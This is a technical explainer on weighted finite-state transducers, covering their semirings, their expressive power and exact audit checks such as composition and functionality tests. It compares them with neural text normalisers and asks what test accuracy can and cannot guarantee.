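# Weighted finite-state transducers as an inspectable model of learned text transformations: what can be proved about them and what neural models lose

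## What is a weighted finite-state transducer, and what would it mean to audit a text transformation with one?

A weighted finite-state transducer (WFST) is an abstract machine that rewrites one string of symbols as another and gives each rewriting a weight, such as a probability or a penalty. It has finitely many states, and a finite list of transitions between them determines everything it can do. Speech recognisers, models of pronunciation and the parts of text-to-speech systems that decide how to say "£5" have all used WFSTs. Algorithms can answer many questions about a transducer for every possible input at once.

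Neural networks now do much of this work. A network learns from examples and needs fewer hand-written rules, but we can't tell from its parameters what it will do with an untested string. Auditing a component means establishing whether a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Even a large test set covers only the inputs it contains. Whether theorems about transducers can help audit a network, or at least bound its mistakes, depends on what those theorems cover.

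### Strings, acceptors and transducers

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, which may be characters, phonemes or whole words, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The empty string, written ε, has no symbols. A language is any set of strings. *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems* (Kaplan and Kay, 1994) gives the standard recursive definition of the regular languages. The empty set is regular, and so is any set whose only member is a single symbol or ε. The union of two regular languages is regular, as is the language formed by joining each string of one to each string of the other. Joining any number of strings from one regular language, with repeats allowed, also produces a regular language. Only languages built in these ways are regular.

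An acceptor is a machine that recognises such a language. It has a finite set of states, some initial and some final, and transitions between them, each labelled with one symbol or ε. It accepts a string if some chain of transitions from an initial state to a final state spells out the string. Stephen Kleene proved that acceptors recognise exactly the regular languages.

Each transition in a transducer has an input label and an output label, either of which may be the empty string ε. The transducer therefore defines a set of string pairs (x, y), which algebraists call a rational relation and Kaplan and Kay call a regular relation. The definition is the same recursion as above, with pairs of symbols in place of single symbols. It treats input and output symmetrically, so swapping the two labels on every transition gives a transducer that maps outputs back to inputs.

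### A small text normaliser

Text normalisation rewrites written text as the words a speaker would say, so that "£5" becomes "five pounds" and "2 mA" becomes "two milliamperes". A toy transducer can handle pounds and milliamperes when the number is a single digit from 2 to 9 (leaving out 1 avoids the singular). It reads characters and writes whole words. It has eight states, numbered 0 to 7, with state 0 initial and state 6 final.

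For "£5", a transition from state 0 to state 1 reads the pound sign and writes nothing. Eight transitions run from state 1 to state 2, one for each digit, and each writes the name of its digit, so reading "5" writes "five". A transition from state 2 to state 6 then reads nothing and writes "pounds". The pound sign comes before the number and the English word comes after it, but the transducer can write "pounds" at state 2 because every path to that state reads a pound sign.

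For "2 mA", eight other transitions lead from state 0 to state 3, each reading a digit and writing its name. A space then leads to state 4 and an "m" to state 5, both with no output, and an "A" leads to state 6 and writes "milliamperes". Real grammars contain overlapping rules, so this one does too. A second transition on "m" leads from state 4 to state 7, as if the unit were also in a separate list of electrical symbols, and an "A" leads from state 7 to state 6 and also writes "milliamperes". States 5 and 7 each have a second transition on "A" that writes "milliamps". The transducer has 25 transitions in all.

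A path is a sequence of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended. An accepting path runs from an initial state to a final state. One accepting path pairs "£5" with "five pounds", while two pair "2 mA" with "two milliamperes", one through state 5 and the other through state 7.

We can audit even this small machine, for example by checking that the spoken number always names the digit in the input. Sixteen transitions read a digit, each writes that digit's name, and no other transition writes a number word, so the property holds for every input. A tester could also have checked this by trying all sixteen inputs. But if we add eight loops at state 3, each reading one more digit and writing its name, the machine accepts infinitely many inputs, while the number of transitions to inspect rises only from 16 to 24.

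The enlarged machine also reads "47 mA" as "four seven milliamperes". It passes the audit but is still a poor normaliser, because the audited property does not cover how English forms its numbers. *Last Words* (Li and Sproat, 2026) describes the same problem in a hand-built grammar for the number names of invented languages. A rule meant to make an exception for the multiplier "one" also applied to every multiplier that starts with the digit 1, such as 12 or 163. An audit would find such a rule only if somebody had first written down the property that it breaks.

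### Weights, semirings and the weight of a pair

Weights let a transducer rank its outputs. *Weighted Finite-State Transducer Algorithms* (Mohri, 2004) gives the example of a word with several pronunciations, each with its own rank or probability. Weighted transducers require two operations, ⊗ to combine the weights along a path and ⊕ to combine the weights of alternative paths.

A semiring is a set of weights with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗. The operation ⊕ is associative and commutative and has a neutral element, 0̄. The operation ⊗ is associative, has a neutral element, 1̄, distributes over ⊕, and gives 0̄ whenever either argument is 0̄. Ordinary addition and multiplication satisfy these conditions, but a semiring need not have subtraction.

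In the full definition in Mohri, in *Weighted Automata Algorithms*, a weighted transducer T consists of an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a set of states, the initial states, the final states, the transitions with their weights, a function λ that gives each initial state a weight, and a function ρ that does so for each final state. If a path π consists of the transitions e₁, …, eₙ, its weight is

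w(π) = w(e₁) ⊗ w(e₂) ⊗ … ⊗ w(eₙ).

The weight that T gives to the pair (x, y) is

T(x, y) = ⊕ λ(start of π) ⊗ w(π) ⊗ ρ(end of π), over all accepting paths π that read x and write y.

If there is no such path, the weight is 0̄. A loop that reads and writes nothing would create infinitely many paths for one pair, so Mohri considers only machines for which the total exists. A weighted acceptor, or weighted automaton, is the one-tape case, in which each transition writes exactly what it reads and the weight belongs to a single string.

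To compute one pair by hand, let the weights in the toy normaliser be probabilities. From state 4, the transition on "m" to state 5 has weight 0.7 and the one to state 7 has weight 0.3. From state 5, "milliamperes" has weight 0.9 and "milliamps" 0.1. From state 7, each has weight 0.5. All other weights, including λ and ρ, are 1. The pair ("2 mA", "two milliamperes") then gets

- through state 5: 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
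- through state 7: 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- in total: 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78.

The same sum for "two milliamps" is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. The two totals add up to 1, so the machine defines a probability distribution over readings of "2 mA". Every other reading has weight 0 and lies outside the machine's support, the set of pairs with non-zero weight.

The formula stays the same when the semiring changes. The table shows the four semirings that Mohri lists and the weight each gives to the pair just computed. In the log and tropical rows, every probability p becomes −ln p, and in the Boolean row, every non-zero probability becomes 1.

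| Semiring | Weights | a ⊕ b | a ⊗ b | 0̄ | 1̄ | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0 and 1 | a or b | a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | non-negative reals and +∞ | a + b | a × b | 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Log | reals and ±∞ | −ln(e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ) | a + b | +∞ | 0 | 0.248 |
| Tropical | reals and ±∞ | min(a, b) | a + b | +∞ | 0 | 0.462 |

The Boolean row shows only that the machine allows this reading, which is all an unweighted transducer can represent. The log row carries the same information as the probability row, since 0.248 is −ln 0.78. The tropical row keeps the lower-weight path, at 0.357 + 0.105 = 0.462, and discards the other, at 1.897. Pereira and Riley, in *Speech Recognition by Composition of Weighted Finite Automata*, describe this as the Viterbi approximation, which uses the probability of the best path in place of the sum over all paths. The approximation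 can change which output ranks first. An output with two paths of probability 0.3 each ranks above an output with a single path of 0.4 in the probability semiring, but below it in the tropical one. A statement about a transducer's "most likely output" therefore needs to specify the semiring.

Tropical weights need not come from probabilities. *Tha* (Yath, 2026) describes a normaliser for Khmer, a language written without spaces between words. Its weights are penalties: 1 for each character treated as plain text, 0.45 for an amount of money of any length, and 0.50 for a bare number. Reading "$5" as money gives a total penalty of 0.45, while reading the dollar sign as text and the 5 as a number gives 1.50, so the path with the lowest total treats "$5" as money.

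The algorithms require ⊗ to distribute over ⊕. Both paths for "2 mA" begin with the same two transitions, and distributivity lets a program process them once, as 1 × 1 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). A machine with thirty two-way choices in a row has over a billion paths but only sixty transitions, and the amount of computation grows with the number of transitions. Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods* that this kind of sum over all accepting paths of an automaton is also central to most loss functions used to train speech networks.

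### Where the machines came from, and what replaced many of them

Transducers were first applied to the sound patterns of language, which phonologists describe with ordered rewriting rules. In Kaplan and Kay's example, an abstract nasal N becomes "m" before a sound made with the lips and "n" elsewhere, which gives "impractical" but "intractable". They credit C. Douglas Johnson with discovering in 1972 that such rules have only finite-state power as long as no rule rewrites its own output. Kaplan and Kay reached the same result independently in the late 1970s. They also showed how to turn each rule into a transducer and merge them all by composition, which makes a single transducer out of two that run in sequence.

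Pereira and Riley, working at AT&T in the mid-1990s, applied weighted transducers to speech recognition. One transducer mapped acoustic observations to speech sounds, a second (in effect a pronunciation dictionary) mapped sounds to words, and a weighted acceptor scored the word sequences. The best path through the combined machine gave the recognised sentence. Text-to-speech adopted transducers at about the same time. *Text normalization using memory augmented neural networks* (2018) traces normalisation from the MITalk system, described in 1987, to Richard Sproat's unified transducer model, published in 1996, which served as the text-analysis module of Bell Labs' multilingual synthesiser.

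Speech recognition has since moved furthest from transducers. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) reports that deep learning cut word error rates by more than half, and that single-network systems were becoming the dominant design. Transducers still have a role there, and *IKFST* (2026) proposes faster algorithms for decoding the output of such networks with WFSTs.

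Text-to-speech systems are more divided in how they normalise text. According to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, most mature commercial systems still work as a pipeline, and simple hand-written rules remain the best way to read an expression such as "£1.99". Research systems often do only rudimentary normalisation and leave the rest to machine learning. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) attributes the continued use of weighted grammars in production to fear of unrecoverable errors, which are fluent outputs that have the wrong meaning and from which a listener cannot work out the original text.

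These production machines are much larger than the toy example. Yath's classifier has 425,482 states and 487,894 transitions. That is too many for a person to read one at a time, so calling a transducer inspectable can only mean that a program can inspect it.

### Learned components

A learned component is a neural network that has acquired its mapping from input strings to output strings by training on examples. In the common design an encoder turns the input symbols into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a decoder then produces the output one symbol at a time. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every symbol in its vocabulary, based on the input and on what it has already written. The probability of a whole output y = y₁ … yₙ, where yₙ is an end marker, is the product

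P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

Large language models usually have no separate encoder and treat the prompt as the start of the sequence, but the product is the same. Decoding is the procedure that selects an output from these probabilities. It may take the most likely symbol at each step, track several candidate outputs, or draw symbols at random. The same network can give different outputs under different procedures, so an auditor has to specify which decoding procedure is part of the learned component.

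Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, built a normaliser on this pattern. It read the characters of an expression, with three words of context on either side, and output words. Its training data came from Kestrel, Google's existing normaliser, whose rules were mostly hand-built finite-state grammars, so the network was learning to imitate a system made largely of transducers.

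Despite its name, a "neural transducer" or "RNN transducer" in speech recognition is a neural network, and the theorems about WFSTs do not apply to it. The name goes back to Alex Graves's *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Battenberg, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses it for systems whose decoding consists purely of neural network operations.

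RNN transducers resemble WFSTs. An RNN transducer adds up the probabilities of all the ways to align a recording with a transcript, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues draw the permitted alignments for one transcript as a small finite automaton. But the probability of each step depends, through the network, on all the symbols written so far, whereas the weight of a step in a WFST depends on earlier symbols only through the current state.

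### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People use the word "guarantee" for at least three different claims about a text transformation.

The strongest kind of claim is that, for every input x in a stated set, the output has a stated relation to x. For example, the toy normaliser satisfies the claim "Whenever the input is a pound sign and a digit, the output ends in 'pounds'". A single counterexample would refute such a claim. Verifiers for ordinary neural networks, such as image classifiers, try to prove claims of the same form.

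A property of the output distribution usually states how much probability goes to acceptable outputs for one fixed input. For the toy normaliser, the path sum gives this probability exactly. For a language model, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds instead. Its program repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response and checks each response that reaches its end. The total probability of the responses that have passed is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable answer, and 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed is an upper bound. If responses with a total probability of 0.95 have passed, 0.01 have failed and 0.04 remain unexplored, the true probability lies between 0.95 and 0.99, with no statistical uncertainty.

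That result is as rigorous as a theorem about a transducer, but it holds for only one prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample them and report a confidence interval, so their claim about prompts in general is again statistical.

Measured accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a particular sample. Sproat and Jaitly's network scored 0.997 on 92,416 tokens of English, but in the same test it read "2 mA" as "two million liters". Of those tokens, 85,755 were ordinary words or punctuation marks and only 142 were measurements, so the overall score is weak evidence of accuracy on the expressions that a normaliser exists to handle.

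Better models make fewer errors, but their accuracy on a test does not prove that they are right on every input. Li and Sproat gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a few dozen example numbers in each of six invented languages, then tested it on 500 unseen numbers below a million. It made no errors in four of the languages, and they traced its apparent errors in the other two to faults in their own set-up, including the badly written rule for "one". They conclude that the problem is practically solved, which seems fair on this evidence.

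Zero errors in 500 random trials is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because at the usual 95% confidence level it is still compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, or some 6,000 misread numbers in that range. With enough computing time, somebody could settle the matter by testing all 999,999 numbers under a fixed decoding procedure. But testing every number is impossible if they can be any length, and Li and Sproat note that in their experience neural models make mistakes in unpredictable places, such as reading the last two digits of 1,234,567 as "seventy six".

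## Which text transformations can a finite-state transducer express?

Proofs about transducers can help with a text transformation only if some transducer can compute it. Automata theorists sort string functions into nested classes by the kind of machine that can compute them. From smallest to largest, the main classes are the sequential, rational, regular and polyregular functions. A functional transducer, which gives each input at most one output, computes a rational function. The word "regular" is confusing because Kaplan and Kay's regular relations are the rational relations, while the regular functions are a larger class than the rational functions.

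### Sequential functions and the cost of looking ahead

A sequential function needs only a deterministic automaton and a single left-to-right pass. *Polyregular functions* (Bojańczyk, 2018) defines the automaton so that each transition reads one letter and writes a string, which may be empty. Each state also has a closing string, which the machine adds to the output if the input ends there. For example, a sequential function can turn "£5" into "five pounds", with "pounds" as the closing string.

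The letter c is harder because it stands for a k sound in "cat" and an s sound in "cent", so a machine that has just read the c can't write anything yet. It can use one extra state to wait for the next letter. If that letter is "a", the machine writes the k sound and the vowel together, and if it is "e", the s sound and the vowel. If the word ends at the c, as in "music", the machine writes the state's closing string, a k sound.

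Longer delays need more states, because the state has to record every letter whose sound the machine has not yet written. With 26 letters, a delay of up to two letters can take 703 states, and a delay of up to four can take 475,255. English sometimes needs a long delay. For example, "photograph" and "photography" have different first vowels, although their first ten letters are the same.

For number names, we can calculate a minimum number of states. Suppose a sequential machine reads the digits of a number below a million and writes its English name in whole words. After the digits 34567, the name begins with "thirty" if the number is complete, but with "three" if a sixth digit follows. The machine can't have written anything yet, so if the input ends here, the whole name has to come from the closing string of the current state. The same is true of all 90,000 five-digit numbers, and their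 names are all different, so the machine needs at least 90,000 states.

A nondeterministic transducer, which can follow several paths at once, needs only nine states. When it reads the first digit, it starts a separate path for each possible number of digits. After that, its state records only how many digits remain and whether a 1 in the tens place must still be combined with the next digit (as in "fourteen"). Paths for the wrong length are rejected because they are not in the final state when the input ends. Kaplan and Kay's transducer for the abstract nasal N uses the same method. It writes "m" on one path and "n" on another, and the "m" path stops if the next sound is not made with the lips.

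### Rational functions and bimachines

With bounded lookahead, guessing only saves states, but with unbounded lookahead it makes new functions possible. Mihov (2019), in *Finite-State Automata, Transducers and Bimachines*, gives a function that leaves a string of a's unchanged but turns a string of a's followed by a "b" into just "b". A sequential machine that has read only a's can't have written anything, since the right output may turn out to be "b". If the input then ends, the machine has to write all the a's in its closing string. It has finitely many closing strings but needs a different one for each number of a's, so it can't compute this function.

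Muscholl and Puppis (2019), in *The many facets of string transducers*, give a general test. Let d(u, v) be the number of letters left in two strings u and v after we remove their longest common beginning. A rational function f is sequential exactly when there is a constant k such that

d(f(u), f(v)) ≤ k × d(u, v) for all inputs u and v.

In Mihov's example, a string of n a's and the same string followed by a "b" are inputs at distance 1. Their outputs are at distance n + 1, so no constant bounds the output distance for every n.

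A bimachine computes rational functions without guessing. It has two deterministic automata, one reading the input from the left and the other from the right. For an input x₁…xₙ, let lᵢ be the state of the left automaton after the first i letters. Let rᵢ be the state of the right automaton after it has read backwards from the end as far as xᵢ₊₁. The output is

ψ(l₀, x₁, r₁) ψ(l₁, x₂, r₂) … ψ(lₙ₋₁, xₙ, rₙ),

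where ψ is a finite table with a string for each combination of left state, letter and right state. In "cent", the right automaton has just read the "e" when it arrives at the "c", so the table can supply the s sound straight away. For Mihov's function, the right automaton records whether the input ends in "b", and if it does, the table writes nothing for each "a". One backward pass and one forward pass are enough, so the running time grows in proportion to the input.

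Bimachines and functional transducers compute the same functions, apart from a technicality about the empty string. But the translation from transducers to bimachines that Muscholl and Puppis describe takes doubly exponential time.

### Why a one-way machine cannot reverse or copy every string

Bojańczyk, Lopez and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularity as seen by Alice and Bob* that a rational function can swap the first and last letters of a string, but can't reverse the whole string or write it twice. We can show this by counting states.

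Suppose a transducer with 1,000 states reverses every string of a's and b's. For any 15-letter string u, it has an accepting path for the input uu. Just after reading the first u on that path, the machine is in one of 1,000 states and has written between 0 and 30 letters of the 30-letter output. That gives at most 1,000 × 31 = 31,000 combinations of state and number of letters written. But there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 choices of u, so two different strings, u and v, must share a combination.

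The first half of the path for uu ends in the state where the second half of the path for vv begins, so joining them gives an accepting path for uv. The correct output for uv is the reverse of v followed by the reverse of u. If the first half of the path wrote at least 15 letters, the output begins with the reverse of u. If it wrote fewer, the output ends with the reverse of v. Both outputs are wrong. A transducer with more states fails in the same way on longer strings, because each extra letter doubles the number of strings, while each extra state adds only two combinations.

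The same argument rules out copying. The output for uu would be uuuu, and with 16-letter strings there are 65,536 choices of u but only 65,000 combinations. The argument requires inputs that vary freely. Muscholl and Puppis point out that if every input is a repetition of "ab", the machine can copy it by writing "ab" for each letter it reads.

### Two-way machines and pebbles

A regular function is one that a deterministic two-way automaton can compute. The input is on a tape between two end markers. At each step, the current state and the letter under the head determine the new state, a string to add to the output, and whether the head moves left, right or not at all. The automaton needs only a few states to reverse or duplicate a string of any length. To reverse a string, it goes to the right end without writing, then outputs each letter on its way back. To duplicate a string, it copies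 the string from left to right, returns to the start without writing, and copies it again.

The output of a two-way automaton grows at most linearly with the length of the input. If the automaton returned to the same position in the same state, it would loop forever, so with s states it takes at most s(n + 2) steps on an input of n letters. If each step writes at most m letters, the output has at most ms(n + 2) letters.

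Squaring a string exceeds this limit. The squaring function writes one copy of the input for each letter in the input and marks that letter in the copy. If the marks are capitals, "abc" becomes "AbcaBcabC". The output has n² letters, which is more than m × s × (n + 2) once n is large enough, so squaring is not regular.

Squaring is polyregular, which means a pebble transducer can compute it. A pebble transducer is a two-way automaton that can also mark positions in the input with a fixed number of pebbles. For squaring, one pebble marks the letter to capitalise while a second, which serves as the reading head, runs through the whole string. The first pebble then moves on by one letter, and the second runs through the string again. With k pebbles, the output can grow as fast as nᵏ, where n is the length of the input.

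The pebbles form a stack, so only the one placed last can move. Bojańczyk explains that without this restriction, pebble automata could simulate any computation that uses logarithmic memory, and no algorithm could decide whether a given pebble automaton accepts any input at all.

### Which good properties survive

All four classes are closed under composition, so running two functions from a class in sequence gives another function in that class. *Lexicographic transductions of finite words* (Filiot, Lhote and Reynier, 2025) states that this closure implies that the preimage of a regular language is always regular. This matters for audits because, if the forbidden outputs form a regular language, an acceptor can recognise the inputs that lead to them. Bojańczyk proves that preimages of regular languages are regular for polyregular functions and shows how to construct the acceptor.

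Copying, which maps w to ww, shows how this can be true even when no one-way transducer can compute the function. Suppose a deterministic acceptor with s states recognises the forbidden outputs, and we want to know whether ww is forbidden. A new acceptor reads w once and keeps a table that lists, for each state of the old acceptor, the state it would reach by reading w from there. Looking up the old acceptor's initial state gives its state after the first w, and looking up that state gives its state after the second. There are at most sˢ possible tables, so the new acceptor is finite, but for s = 10 it could have ten billion states.

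The image of a regular language under a regular function, however, may not be regular. For example, copying maps the regular set of all strings to the set of all doubled strings, which is not regular. For regular functions and more expressive classes, a finite-state acceptor therefore cannot always describe the possible outputs exactly.

| Class | Preimage of a regular language | Image of a regular language | Growth of the output | Can an algorithm decide whether two functions are equal? |
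|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | regular | regular | linear | yes |
| Rational | regular | regular | linear | yes |
| Regular | regular | not always regular | linear | yes |
| Polyregular | regular | not always regular | polynomial | open in April 2026 |

Bojańczyk, Fabiański and Stefański (2026), in *Polyregular equivalence is undecidable in higher-order types*, call the last entry in the table the outstanding open problem about polyregular functions. Lhote and Ohlmann (2026), in *Expregular functions*, prove that preimages of regular languages are also regular for a larger class of functions, whose outputs can grow exponentially.

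Choosing the best output of a weighted transducer for each input can define a function that is not rational, or even polyregular. Suppose a machine with tropical weights has two branches. One adds a penalty of 1 for each "a" and writes "x" at the end, while the other adds 1 for each "b" and writes "y". The output with the lowest penalty is "x" whenever the input has fewer a's than b's. Those inputs do not form a regular language, because a finite-state acceptor can't keep an unlimited count. The pairs that the machine allows still form a rational relation. The guarantee about preimages therefore covers what a weighted transducer allows, but not always what it ranks first.

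### Where linguistic tasks fall

Context-dependent rewrite rules can express more than a finite-state transducer can only if a rule rewrites its own output. Kaplan and Kay's example is an optional rule that inserts "ab" between an "a" and a "b". Applied repeatedly to its own output, it turns "ab" into "aabb", then "aaabbb" and so on. Every result has as many a's as b's, which a finite-state machine can't enforce at unlimited length. *Forgotten Islands of Regularity in Phonology* mentions that grammars with rules that rewrite their own output remain finite-state if the rules rewrite only at one end of the string.

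A rule may still use its own output as context. Kaplan and Kay discuss a rule that shortens a long vowel if the vowel of the preceding syllable is long. In Gidabal, an Australian language, the rule applies from left to right, so four long vowels in a row become long, short, long, short. In Slovak, it applies from right to left or everywhere at once, either of which gives long, short, short, short. A one-way transducer can model either version, because its transitions refer to both the input and the output. For a left-to-right rule, it checks the left context in the output and the right context in the input, and for a right-to-left rule, it does the opposite.

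Spelling-to-sound rules have much the same form, and a transducer can store a finite list of exceptions as separate paths. Inflection is mostly finite-state too. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* finds transducers adequate for word formation in a very wide range of languages, except for unbounded reduplication, which copies a whole word. Malay and Indonesian form plurals this way, as in "buku-buku" ("books"). A transducer can handle partial reduplication, such as the extra syllable in the Greek perfect "gegrapha" from "grapho", because the copied part has a limited length.

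The function that maps numbers to their names is a finite list over a bounded range, so it is sequential in principle. Over an unbounded range, its class depends on the naming system. If a language named ever larger powers by repeating "million", each group of six digits would need one more "million" than the group to its right. The length of the name would then grow with the square of the number of digits, so the function would be polyregular but not regular.

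Whether a transducer can reorder words in translation depends on how much text has to move. It can turn French "voiture rouge" into "red car" by storing the noun in its state, which requires one state per noun in the vocabulary. It can't exchange two phrases of unlimited length, by the same counting argument as for reversal. Muscholl and Puppis give the example of rewriting "Alan M. Turing" as "Turing, Alan M." in a bibliography. If a surname can be any string of letters, this function is regular but not rational. They compute it with a streaming string transducer, which reads the input once and keeps pieces of the output in registers. These machines compute exactly the regular functions.

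### Not finite-state, or too large to build

A proof that a function is not rational always relies on inputs having no maximum length. With a maximum, the function is a finite table that some sequential machine can compute, so in practice the machine's size matters more than its existence.

*Finite-State Non-Concatenative Morphotactics* relies on this fact for Malay. No finite-state machine can reduplicate arbitrary words, but one can store a finite list of words with their doubled forms. For 50,000 words of eight letters, a separate path for each word takes fewer than 400,000 states, which is slightly smaller than Yath's Khmer classifier. By the counting argument above, copying every possible 16-letter string would take more than six billion states, while a two-way automaton needs only a handful.

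The practical size limit also depends on the available hardware. Kaplan and Kay worked out how to compile rewrite rules into transducers by the early 1980s but did not publish the full method until 1994. The lecture slides *Phonology and Computational Phonology* attribute the delay to the computers of 1980, which were not powerful enough to compile the rule sets.

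## What can be checked exactly about a transducer?

In most exact checks on a transducer, an algorithm uses composition to combine the transducer with small machines that describe the property being checked, then searches the result for a path from an initial state to a final one. Kaplan and Kay used composition to merge ordered rewrite rules into a single machine.

### How composition works

Suppose a transducer T₁ maps strings x to strings z, and a transducer T₂ maps strings z to strings y. Their composition T₁ ∘ T₂ maps x directly to y. Mohri defines its weights as

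(T₁ ∘ T₂)(x, y) = ⊕ T₁(x, z) ⊗ T₂(z, y), over all strings z.

In the probability semiring, composition follows the usual rule for a two-step process. We multiply the probabilities of the two steps, then add up the products over every possible intermediate string.

There may be infinitely many such strings, so the algorithm can't try them one by one. Instead it runs the two machines side by side, and each state of the composition is a pair (q₁, q₂) with one state from each machine. The algorithm starts with a queue of the pairs of initial states. For each pair in the queue, it matches each transition out of q₁ with every transition out of q₂ that reads the symbol the first one writes. If T₁ can read a and write b with weight w₁, and T₂ can read b and write c with weight w₂, the composition gets a transition that reads a and writes c with weight w₁ ⊗ w₂. This transition leads to the pair of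 states that the two original transitions lead to, and the algorithm adds that pair to the queue if it is new. A pair is final if both of its states are final.

The number of pairs can't exceed the product of the two state counts, so the queue eventually empties. If we measure a machine's size as its number of states plus its number of transitions, the running time and the size of the result grow at most in proportion to the product of the two sizes. The result is often much smaller because the algorithm creates only the pairs it can reach.

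For example, a speech synthesiser may need a pause mark between a number and its unit. A pause inserter with three states, A, B and C, can add one. It copies a number word on the way from A to B, writes a pause without reading anything on the way from B to C, and copies a unit word on the way back to A, which is both initial and final. Composing the eight-state toy normaliser with this machine could produce 24 state pairs, but only 13 are reachable.

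The empty symbol ε complicates the matching. When the normaliser reads a space and writes nothing, the pause inserter stays in its current state, and the normaliser does the same when the inserter writes its pause. If both machines can make such a move, the moves can happen in either order or at the same time, and each choice creates another path for the same result.

This happens with "2 mA". After writing "two", the normaliser reads the space and the "m" without writing anything. The inserter can write the pause before, between or after these two moves, or at the same time as either of them, which makes five paths where there should be one. The reading "two milliamperes" had probability 0.78, so the version with a pause would have a probability of 5 × 0.78 = 3.9, which is impossible because it is greater than 1. In the tropical semiring the repetition doesn't change the result, because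 the minimum of five equal penalties is the same penalty.

Mohri solves the problem by placing a filter, a transducer with three states, between the two machines. The filter lets them make their silent moves together while both have one, and then the machine with moves left makes the rest alone. This leaves exactly one of the five paths. Because the filter has a fixed size, it doesn't change how the computation needed for composition grows.

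Composition also requires a commutative semiring, where a ⊗ b = b ⊗ a. Suppose T₁ and T₂ each copy a string of n a's, with weight u per letter in T₁ and v per letter in T₂. The definition gives the composition the weight uⁿ ⊗ vⁿ, but the algorithm multiplies the weights one pair of transitions at a time and gets (u ⊗ v)ⁿ. These are equal if ⊗ is commutative. If the weights are strings and ⊗ joins them, however, the results for n = 3 are "uuuvvv" and "uvuvuv". Mohri proves that in such a semiring a finite-state transducer can't always represent the composition, and that replacing ⊗ with another operation doesn't help. The restriction rarely matters in practice, because multiplying probabilities and adding penalties are both commutative.

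### Images, preimages and a currency audit

Exact checks use inversion, which swaps input and output labels, and projection, which erases one of the two labels and leaves an acceptor for either the machine's inputs or its outputs. Both operations take time proportional to the size of the machine.

We can compose an acceptor with a transducer T by treating the acceptor as a transducer that copies the strings it accepts. If R accepts a set of inputs, then R ∘ T is T restricted to those inputs, and erasing its input labels leaves an acceptor for the image, the set of outputs that T can produce from them. If S accepts a set of outputs, then erasing the output labels of T ∘ S leaves an acceptor for the preimage, the set of inputs that can lead to those outputs. Both acceptors are finite, so the image and preimage of a regular language under a finite-state transducer are regular.

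Suppose somebody extends the toy normaliser to euros by adding two transitions. One leads from state 0 to state 1, reads the euro sign and writes nothing. The other leads from state 2 to state 6, reads nothing and writes "euros". The machine now turns "€5" into "five euros", so a quick test of the new feature could pass. We want to know whether any input containing "£" can produce an output containing "euros".

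R has two states, one for "no pound sign so far" and one for "pound sign seen", and only the latter is final. S does the same for the word "euros". The states of R ∘ T ∘ S are triples, and 13 of the 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 possible triples are reachable. One reachable triple consists of "pound sign seen", state 6 and "euros seen". All three of its states are final, so the property fails. The path to this triple reads "£2" and writes "two euros", which is a counterexample. A search that visits the triples in order of their distance from the start finds a shortest counterexample.

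The counterexample also shows where the bug is. State 1 no longer records which currency sign the machine has read, so both signs can lead to both words. We can fix this by giving euros two states of their own in place of states 1 and 2. The repaired machine has ten states, so there are 40 possible triples. Only 12 are reachable, and none of those has three final states. This proves that no input containing "£" can produce "euros".

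Mohri describes trimming, a linear-time operation that removes every state that lies on no accepting path. If trimming the composition leaves nothing, the property holds. For the faulty machine, it leaves four states and ten transitions, which together contain all eight wrong readings, from "£2" to "£9". If the normaliser accepted numbers of any length, a machine of about this size would describe an infinite set of mistakes.

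If the composition is empty, a weighted transducer can't rank a forbidden output first, because it doesn't allow one. A non-empty composition doesn't prove that the transducer ever ranks a forbidden output first, because it may rank a correct one higher every time. For example, the faulty normaliser would read "£5" correctly if writing "euros" carried a penalty of 5 and writing "pounds" carried none, though it would then also read "€5" as "five pounds". An auditor who finds a counterexample has to check what else the transducer allows for that input, and at what weight.

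Acceptable outputs are often easier to describe than forbidden ones. If a deterministic acceptor describes the acceptable outputs, we can turn it into an acceptor for the forbidden ones in linear time by adding a dead-end state for the missing transitions and then swapping the final and non-final states. A nondeterministic acceptor must be determinised first, which can make it exponentially larger, so whether the check is practical can depend on how an auditor writes down the property.

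### Whether two machines, or two paths, always agree

A normaliser that feeds a synthesiser should usually produce one reading for each input. A transducer T is functional if it has at most one output for each input. We can test this by running two copies of T on the same input and checking whether their outputs can differ. Composing the inverse of T with T produces this double machine, whose states are pairs of states of T. *Squaring transducers* (Béal, Carton and colleagues) uses this idea to decide whether a transducer is functional and whether it computes a sequential function.

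The two copies may write the same text at different times, so the algorithm tracks the delay, which is the text that one copy has written and the other has not yet written. Suppose T is functional and some pair of states lies on an accepting path of the double machine. The complete outputs must be equal, so what the copies write after this pair must make up for the delay exactly. The rest of the path therefore determines the delay, and every route to the pair must produce the same delay.

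The algorithm trims the double machine, then visits each remaining pair and records its delay. T is not functional if the two copies' outputs conflict, if two paths to the same pair give different delays, or if a final pair has a nonempty delay. Otherwise T is functional. A transducer with n states has at most n² pairs, and the test takes polynomial time.

The original toy normaliser fails this test because both copies can be in state 5, from which one writes "milliamperes" and the other "milliamps". If we delete the two transitions that write "milliamps", the machine passes, even though "2 mA" still has one path through state 5 and another through state 7. If the path through state 7 wrote "milliamperes" after the "m" instead of after the "A", the pair (5, 7) would have a delay of one word, which the next transition would remove.

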